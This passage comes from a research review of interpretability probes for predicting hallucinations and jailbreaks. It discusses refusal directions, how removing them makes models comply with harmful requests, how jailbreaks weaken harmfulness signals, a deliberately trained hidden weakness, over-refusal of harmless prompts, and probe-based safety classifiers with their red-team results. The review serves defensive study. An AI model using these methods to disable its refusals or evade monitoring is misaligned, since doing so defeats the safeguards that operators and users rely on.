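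| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Another table in the paper gives somewhat different figures for Mistral in the first and last rows, but the pattern is the same. Sampling five answers and comparing them did no better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 for both models.

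The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. That seems right for these probes, but LLaMA's 0.69 is clearly above chance, and other layers or more training data might raise it. The result therefore does not show that hidden states contain no information about truth. In the last row, page views alone detected LLaMA's unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, so performance on even the easy part of the task depends heavily on how well known the person is.

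These results help to explain why the same detector can do well on one dataset and poorly on another. Suppose a single probe ranked both kinds of error as well as LLaMA's last-token probes did. If s is the share of errors that are associated, its overall AUROC would be

0.69s + 0.93(1 − s)

With 16 per cent associated errors, as in LLaMA's answers, this gives an AUROC of 0.89. With equal numbers of associated and unassociated errors, it gives 0.81, although neither the probe nor the model has changed. A real detector would probably do worse, because including associated errors in the training data lowered the AUROC on unassociated ones from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

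Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. After training on questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28 per cent of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not separate these two groups. When they trained it on questions that led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions of that kind.

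This fits the high score that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe gave to a wrong birth year for A. A. Milne. However, Cheang's queries cover short facts about people, and the split between the two kinds of error may be different in long answers.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

In earlier work, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the hidden states along these directions changed how often the chat model refused to answer. It also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the last token, which is the second step of recall. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

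Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model received a question about a person, features associated with declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed those features. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model invented an answer instead of declining.

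Something similar could happen without any intervention, when a model recognises a name but has not learned the fact being asked about. Recognition would then suppress the refusal even though the model has no correct answer to recall. A probe that mainly detects recognition would rate the resulting answer as safe.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucinations. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its contribution to the output of its layer:

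contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the layer's total output vector

They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier kept at most about one neuron in 3,000. On balanced sets of right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, it was correct 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the ranges were 66 to 76 per cent and 53 to 67 per cent. On questions about things that do not exist, the classifier scored 72 to 97 per cent for five of the models but only 43 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier using random neurons did better.

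To find out what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. At higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The effect was uneven, and in some models compliance fell again at certain factors, perhaps because large changes in activity produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. Still, the result connects hallucinations with jailbreaks, since both can come from a tendency to give the user an answer.

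The experiment measured compliance, so it does not show that these neurons make ordinary factual answers wrong. Two 2026 studies tested that more directly and got different results. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched off such neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This changed the share of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling the neurons' activity changed it even less. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not a useful way to control it.

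In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), switching off seven to nine neurons in each of two models significantly lowered the accuracy of the answers, while switching off random neurons in the same layers did not. The paper takes this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role. But if they caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The drop suggests that they help produce answers in general, right or wrong, which would also fit the results on compliance.

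The classifiers also transferred poorly between kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi trained them on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the classifiers were tested on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on a different kind. Classifiers trained on trivia questions scored 0.861 on trivia but only 0.510 to 0.634 on the other kinds. This test was harder than the one Gao and colleagues used, which moved only between sets of factual questions. Some of the tasks ask the model to choose a label, such as whether a financial statement is positive or whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and a wrong label is not quite a hallucination.

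Transfer was best between legal and science questions, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects need similar reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple choice, so the shared format could explain the result. Some transfers reversed the ranking. In a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, for example, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take such reversals as evidence that the same neurons play opposite roles in different subjects, but some test sets were very small, with as few as 26 questions. The choice of neurons also varied with the random seed used in training. On average, only 47 per cent of the neurons chosen in either of two runs were chosen in both.

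### The refusal direction

For refusals, the best-known intervention comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Like the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the refusal direction r is a difference between two average hidden states, here that of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. Researchers can then strengthen this signal while the model runs:

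h′ = h + αr

Here h is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the intervention. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it from the hidden states made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. The direction therefore passed both tests, which researchers have applied to few of the signals used for prediction.

More recent work shows that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds concerned safety, others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and one concerned harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6,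 on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model originally refused half of each group. With most directions, refusals rose to 90 per cent or more in both groups, and the share of correct decisions stayed near 50 per cent. The directions mainly changed how the model refused. For example, some led it to give a safety warning, while others led it to say that the request was unclear.

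At these strengths, however, the models refused nearly everything, so refusal rates could hardly have differed between directions. Joad and colleagues report that at weaker strengths, which allow a better comparison, the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect slightly more gradually. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect even at the strength reported.

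Removing the directions produced larger differences. Removing the direction for just one kind of refusal stopped at most 14 per cent of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, 39 per cent of Llama's and 74 per cent of Qwen's, and usually far fewer. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 81, 70 and 87 per cent respectively. This suggests that the kinds of refusal share a component that examples of any one kind capture only partly. The paper's claim that removing the main safety direction makes safety refusals collapse is hard to reconcile with its table, in which this removal stopped only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals.

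A signal can control refusal without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Sun (2026) that separates a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal. If a jailbreak affects the refusal direction more than the harm direction, a probe for harm may give a high score to a prompt that the model is about to answer.

### How jailbreaks change the harmfulness signal

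A jailbreak can also make a harmful request look less harmful inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky studied this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using an older model, Vicuna 13B, with 24 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They had ChatGPT rewrite each request as a harmless question with similar wording, and computed a harmfulness direction from the differences in hidden states between the two versions. Plain harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with this direction, and successful kinds of jailbreak had clearly lower values. This may be one reason successful attacks scored lower than failed ones in the matched-prompt tests of Luo and colleagues. But the drop varied between kinds of jailbreak, so it cannot explain every success.

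Ball and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of jailbreak work through a shared mechanism. For each kind, they averaged the change it made to the model's hidden states, then subtracted that average while the model processed other jailbreaks. They tested each subtraction on 20 previously successful attacks from each of 12 kinds of jailbreak. The averages below come from their full table of results.

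| Change subtracted | Attacks that still succeeded, average |
|---|---|
| That of an effective jailbreak (11 of the 12 kinds) | 0% to 4% |
| That of the remaining kind | 13% |
| That of translating the request into Italian | 38% |
| A random vector of the same length | 79% |

The result suggests that attacks can share internal effects even when a probe trained on some of them transfers poorly to others, as Kirch and colleagues' probes did. In the most informative control, translating prompts into Italian almost never worked as a jailbreak, yet subtracting the effect of translation stopped more than half of the attacks. Part of the benefit may therefore come from subtracting an effect that any change to the prompt would have, and only the rest from a mechanism specific to jailbreaks.

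In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmful and safe prompts in five Llama and Vicuna models, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-2-7B, some kinds looked safe to the probes at every layer, while others looked safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. They caution that an accurate probe does not show that the model relies on the difference the probe detects when it refuses.

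They also measured how much individual attention heads pushed Llama-2-7B towards words of refusal or agreement. With two of the seven kinds of jailbreak, the main refusal head was as active as it was for plain harmful prompts, but the main agreement head, normally almost inactive for plain harmful prompts, rose to 98 per cent of its level for safe prompts. A monitor that measured only the refusal signal would miss this change in the balance between refusing and agreeing. The paper's summary, that every kind of jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal, is wrong for these two. The analysis calculates what each head adds to the output without changing the heads, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

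Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, intervened by skipping the layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts were easiest to tell apart. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusal training, this stopped 78 per cent of jailbreaks and left the responses to 94 per cent of harmless prompts intact. They do not conclude that those layers cause the harmful behaviour. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, including any computation needed to write a coherent answer.

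### Signals earlier in the prompt

Doda found that a last-token reading can miss a signal that is present earlier in the prompt. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so text added after a harmful request can't change the request's hidden states, although text placed before it can. By the last token, the model has combined the request with the rest of the prompt, and the signal may be weaker.

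In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) located this signal by copying hidden states from one prompt to another. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differ in a key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They ran the harmless prompt, replaced its hidden states at one token and three neighbouring layers with those from the harmful prompt, and checked whether the model refused.

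Copying the states from before the key word had no effect, as expected, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Copying the state of the key word itself caused refusals even from early layers, but this is partly equivalent to reinserting the word. Just after the key word, for example at the question mark, copying states from early layers had little effect, while copying them from middle layers triggered refusals most strongly. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Because Hu and colleagues added the signal and did not remove it, their experiment shows that these states can trigger a refusal, but not that they are necessary for one.

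They used this finding to build a detector, SALO, which reads all the prompt's tokens across several layers and keeps the strongest local signals. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts that contained no known jailbreaks. The table compares SALO with a linear probe on two kinds of attack. Each detector's threshold allows false alarms on 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which look dangerous.

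| Model and attack | Attacks that failed without a detector | Flagged by the linear probe | Flagged by SALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 71.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 44.6% | 71.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | 88.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B, AutoDAN | 3.2% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

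SALO did much better than the linear probe on Mistral, but the probe already did well on AutoDAN prompts in the other two models. The share of attacks flagged includes some that would have failed anyway, so a high share doesn't rule out the problem that Luo and colleagues found. On Llama, 11.7 per cent of GCG attacks succeeded and SALO missed 14.6 per cent of all GCG attacks, so it could have missed every successful one. On Mistral, 96.8 per cent of AutoDAN attacks succeeded and SALO missed 1.2 per cent of all AutoDAN attacks, so it must have caught nearly all the successful ones.

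A detector's results depend heavily on how it combines signals from different tokens. When Hu and colleagues' detector, SALO, averaged the local signals in Llama instead of keeping the strongest, the share of AutoDAN prompts it flagged fell from 100 per cent to zero. But taking the maximum made Doda's last-token probe flag harmless requests. This may be because the probe was trained only on the last token of each prompt, while SALO was trained on all positions. Doda got better results by modelling how the hidden states change along the prompt, which caught many of the missed jailbreaks with fewer false alarms.

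Reading earlier tokens can help only if the model recognises the harm at some point. Hu and colleagues note that if the model fails to decode an encoded request, the signal may never appear. This could partly explain why Luo and colleagues' intent score fell to chance when they encoded both harmful and harmless prompts.

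## Comparisons across many models

The forecasts discussed so far concern single prompts or answers. An operator choosing between models, or deciding which to test first, needs to know which model will fail more often. For that prediction, each model counts as one case. Ten thousand answers from each of 20 models give precise estimates of 20 failure rates, but still only 20 cases to train a predictor on.

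The models in these comparisons are also not independent, because developers often build several from the same base. Gao and colleagues found that their neuron classifiers, trained on chat models, still predicted hallucinations in the base models from which the chat models were built, although the original thresholds became unreliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), an audit of a small, hand-picked group of models, treats its p-values as descriptive only, partly because the models are not a random sample.

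### Similar internals and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether a jailbreak that works on one model is more likely to work on another when the two represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Hidden states from different models cannot be compared number by number, since they can differ in length and their positions have no shared meaning. The researchers compared neighbours instead. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and took the hidden state of the last prompt token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest hidden states. Then, counting over all instructions:

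similarity = neighbours found in both models / neighbours found in either model

If two models' lists of 100 entries share 60, together they contain 140 distinct entries, so their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Similarities above 0.5 were rare.

To measure transfer, they applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model, and it counted as successful on the target model if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher. The AUROC measures how well strength on the source model predicts success on the target model.

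No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore suggests that attacks may transfer, but low similarity is only weak evidence that they won't. The main text gives no correlation coefficient. It describes a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are successive releases of Llama 70B.

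Only 190 of the 380 pairs are distinct, because each pair is counted in both directions even though the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same either way. Of these 190, 57 join two models from the same family, which are likely to share training data as well as weaknesses. The researchers also chose the layer depth because it predicted transfer best, which may have inflated the result.

In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues deliberately increased the similarity between models by training three of them on answers that a model from another family had given to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added each trained model's own refusals to preserve its safety behaviour. Training Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's answers raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three cases, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated, so family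 membership is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the training also made the models' answers more alike, so the experiment doesn't show that similar hidden states cause jailbreaks to transfer. The rise in transfer also did not closely follow the rise in similarity.

### A vulnerable layer that moves

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested whether the weakness in 12 open models stayed in one place, which would make it easier to predict. They added random noise to the hidden states of one layer at a time while each model answered 100 harmful requests. They scaled the noise to match the average and spread of the original hidden state so that the text stayed coherent.

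In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, noise at the most vulnerable layer produced harmful answers to 41 per cent of the requests, and noise in at least one layer did so for 96 per cent. The higher figure is less alarming given that the attack could be tried at each of the model's 32 layers. If every layer had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the attack would work in at least one layer for 97 per cent of requests.

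Gu and colleagues then trained six models to keep refusing despite noise at their vulnerable layers. They trained for only 20 steps, then blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability. The table gives the results on requests held out for testing.

| Model | Most vulnerable layer, before and after | Attack success there, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 17, 16 | 33%, 20% |
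| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 9, 7 | 60%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 27, 14 | 44%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 14, 19 | 36%, 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 23, 15 | 40%, 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 17, 14 | 35%, 30% |

In every model, the attack was less successful after training and the most vulnerable layer had moved. That layer also differed between the base and chat versions of the same model. Some of these moves may be noise. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the layers on either side of layer 17 were equally vulnerable before training, so the move to layer 14 is weak evidence of a real change. A move from layer 27 to layer 14 is less likely to be noise. A vulnerability score tied to one layer would need to be rechecked after any further training.

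*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the components behind refusal were concentrated in a fine-tuned Llama model but spread out in Gemma models, where their arrangement depended on how the models were trained to refuse. Changing a single attention head did not reliably steer safety behaviour across these arrangements.

### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model hallucinate more. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to predict such changes from a direction in the hidden states. They studied three traits, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination.

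The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the researchers average the hidden states for each group of answers. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector, v, is the first average minus the second, the same calculation that gives the refusal direction.

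Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets with various faults, such as invented facts or wrong mathematics. For each resulting model, they measured how far its hidden states had shifted along v and how strongly its answers showed the trait. The two measures correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 across traits and models. Shifts along a different trait's vector also correlated with how strongly the answers showed the trait being measured, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the correlation reflects a general effect of training on bad data. All the fine-tuned models come from the same two original models, so these results are weak evidence about comparisons between models from different families.

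By the time an operator can measure this shift, the model is already trained and could simply be tested for hallucinations. Screening the data beforehand is more useful. For each training example, the original model writes its own answer to the same prompt, and the screen compares the two answers:

d = average of (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

Here h_training and h_own are the average hidden states of the training answer and the model's own answer, and |v| is the length of v. If the training answers average 5 along the hallucination direction and the model's own answers average 2, then d is 3, and training on this data is likely to push the model towards hallucination. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because some prompts produce high values whatever the answer. Chen and colleagues found that training on datasets with a higher d led to more of the trait. The same score can rank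 single examples for removal, but this requires generating an extra answer for each one.

A vector built this way describes a model that has been told to make things up, so it may be less sensitive to data that trains a model to make confident mistakes, such as the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

The directions seem fairly durable within one line of models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22 per cent of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and these early directions could still largely steer the finished chat model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) mapped many traits in two open models but leaves open whether such a map applies to other models.

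Some side effects of fine-tuning are predictable without internals. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how far the behaviour spread to others. They converted each rate to a probit, its position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. On this scale, the rates in two subjects followed roughly a straight line:

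probit(rate in new subject) = α + β · probit(rate in trained subject)

With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, a rate of 84 per cent in the trained subject predicts 31 per cent in the new one. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They did not test hallucination. Their method needs a model that is already fine-tuned, whereas the persona-vector screen needs only the original model and the data. The line can change with the training method. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three.

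### Predicting susceptibility from answers alone

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, collected answers from 82 models across 24 providers and used the 79 with complete data for prediction. They used no model internals, so they could include closed models such as GPT-4o.

A separate text encoder turned each answer into a vector. The distance between two models depended on how much their answers to the same prompts differed, and the researchers placed the models in an eight-dimensional space that roughly preserved these distances. They predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate from its position relative to models already tested, then combined this prediction with the success rate measured on the few prompts the new model had answered.

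With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the combined method identified the most susceptible quarter of models with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.94. This metric is the share of flagged models that are susceptible, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more of them. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

Most of that performance comes from ordinary testing. At 50 prompts, the combined method gave 84 per cent of the weight to the measured success rate, and its average error was only 0.003 lower than the measured rate's alone. The models' positions alone scored 0.87. Positions helped more with only five prompts, where they scored 0.67 and the measured rate scored 0.59. Combining the two cut the average error by about 0.05.

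The 0.94 figure relies on a keyword judge, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is not extremely short. Nguyen and colleagues showed that such a judge can badly inflate success rates. But inflation matters less for ranking models, and a GPT-4o-mini judge ranked the 79 models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87.

A more serious concern is that some test models may be closely related to training models. Helm and colleagues split the models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and the collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, which could be in both sets. Once it had five prompts, the combined method beat a forecast based on each provider's average. This only partly addresses the concern, because one provider's models can differ greatly, and a closely related model is a better guide than the average.

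A model's susceptibility depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, as well as on its weights. When Helm and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, its jailbreak success rate ranged from 22 to 80 per cent. With 50 prompts, their method identified the most susceptible configurations with a score of 0.86. Anyone forecasting susceptibility from internal states would likewise have to read those states under the system prompt the operator intends to use.

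### What access to internals adds

Fifty test prompts can't reveal a weakness that none of them triggers. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained such a weakness into altered versions of three small models. The altered models were trained to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when a fixed vector was added to the hidden states of one middle layer. The table compares each original model with its altered version.

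| Test (original, altered) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Probe's score gap between unsafe and safe answers | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Harmful answers when an attack alters hidden states | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Fine-tuning steps until 80% of answers are harmful | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

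Changing the hidden states or the weights exposed the weakness, which the direct requests and a standard probe trained on the original model both missed. Access to internals therefore helped in these models because it let the researchers intervene. The hidden states at the last prompt token did place the altered models close to openly harmful ones, but this measurement relied on a direction that an auditor could compute only after training a harmful version for comparison.

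A stronger behavioural test, the GCG attack, also revealed the difference in the one model where Jiang and colleagues tried it. The attack succeeded on 52 per cent of requests to the altered Llama and 16 per cent of requests to the original. The results do not show that such models are common. In four ordinary safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the same interventions revealed no large hidden weakness, although Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when pushed in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 when pushed in a random one.

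None of these studies directly compares predictions from internal states with predictions from answers across a broad collection of models. Angell and colleagues measured similarity only from hidden states, and Helm and colleagues only from answers. Their collections share about eight models, including several Llamas, so a direct comparison would be practical. It would use the same open models and the same number of prompts for both methods, and hold out whole model families for testing. Until someone runs it, the case for using internal states to rank models by susceptibility is weak, since a short behavioural test already does this well. The case is stronger for screening training data before there is a fine-tuned model to test, and for finding weaknesses that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

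## Probes in deployed systems

Harmful prompts are much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings, as they did for Gemma 2 2B's rare addition errors. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

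| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged exchanges are harmful, less than 1 per cent. If the service refused every flagged exchange, it would block 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

The usual remedy is to run a probe that takes little compute on every exchange, and a slower, more accurate check on those the probe flags. If the second check correctly flagged 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges it received and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the system would refuse about 86 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges. Nearly half of the refusals would be correct, and the slower check would run on only 1 per cent of the traffic. This assumes that the second check is as accurate on exchanges the probe misclassifies as on others, which is probably optimistic. The second check also cannot catch the ten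 harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

### Reusing a model's own activations

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that screened prompts and answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

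In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for a detector that would need less compute by reusing the hidden states the main model already computes. They used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They applied the probes only to the prompt.

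One probe averaged the hidden states over all tokens. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, because a short harmful passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. Another probe gave each token a score s and kept a running average:

EMAₜ = 0.5 · sₜ + 0.5 · EMAₜ₋₁

The prompt's score is the highest value this running average reaches. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.06, but the running average reaches 0.90. A single token scoring 0.9 would raise the running average only to about 0.48.

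The researchers compared detectors at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, because ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates. The running-average probe did better than a separate classifier that used about 2 per cent as much computation as the main model, but worse than one that used 9 per cent. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25 per cent.

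They then used the probe to decide which prompts a full-sized classifier should examine. The cost is

total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of classifier

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as the main model, the classifier costs 100 per cent, and f is 0.05, the total is 5.1 per cent. Combinations of this kind cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. These costs are illustrative, since the real ones are confidential. The attack prompts came partly from people who had been trying to defeat other classifiers, so the study could not show how the probes would hold up against people attacking them directly.

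### Constitutional Classifiers++

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) uses a probe to screen live traffic for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike its predecessor, the system evaluates each answer together with the prompt, because some attacks had made the prompt and the answer each look harmless when read alone.

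At every token, the probe reads the hidden states from all layers, joined into one vector. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, using fewer layers consistently made detection worse. Reading every layer still takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

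During training, the probe's raw score (before the sigmoid) at each token is averaged with the scores of the previous 15 tokens, so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, because this requires storing only one number.

The labels posed a further problem. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe must judge the text as it appears. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore gave more weight to positions with high scores:

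loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, sigmoid(zₜ)), with wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the smoothed score at token t, y is the label, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3 at three positions. The last position gets 99 per cent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, so the low scores at the first two positions add very little. If it is harmless, the loss is 3.03, because one confident false alarm would be enough to block the answer.

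When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break the safeguards), the probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. The probe and the classifier therefore make partly different mistakes, which is why combining them helps. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

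From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, which scores live exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges (55,000 per million), and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal (500 per million). If 100 of every million exchanges were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would be mistakes. Nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the real traffic contained, so the share that the system caught cannot be calculated from these figures.

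The evidence on missed attacks comes from red-teaming in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Extra computation (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
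|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the reduction in refusals is less so. Anthropic describes the 0.05 per cent refusal rate as an 87 per cent drop, but that is relative to the 0.38 per cent reported for the original system. In the table, the previous generation had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, and both systems without a probe refused less often than the final system.

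Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and no attack drew out answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But one vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison with earlier systems. At the rate found for the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. At the last generation's rate they would produce 3.7 on average, and there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, which makes their rates harder to compare. The results are good evidence that the probe cut the defence's computation to about an eighth without obviously weakening it, but not that it made the defence stronger.

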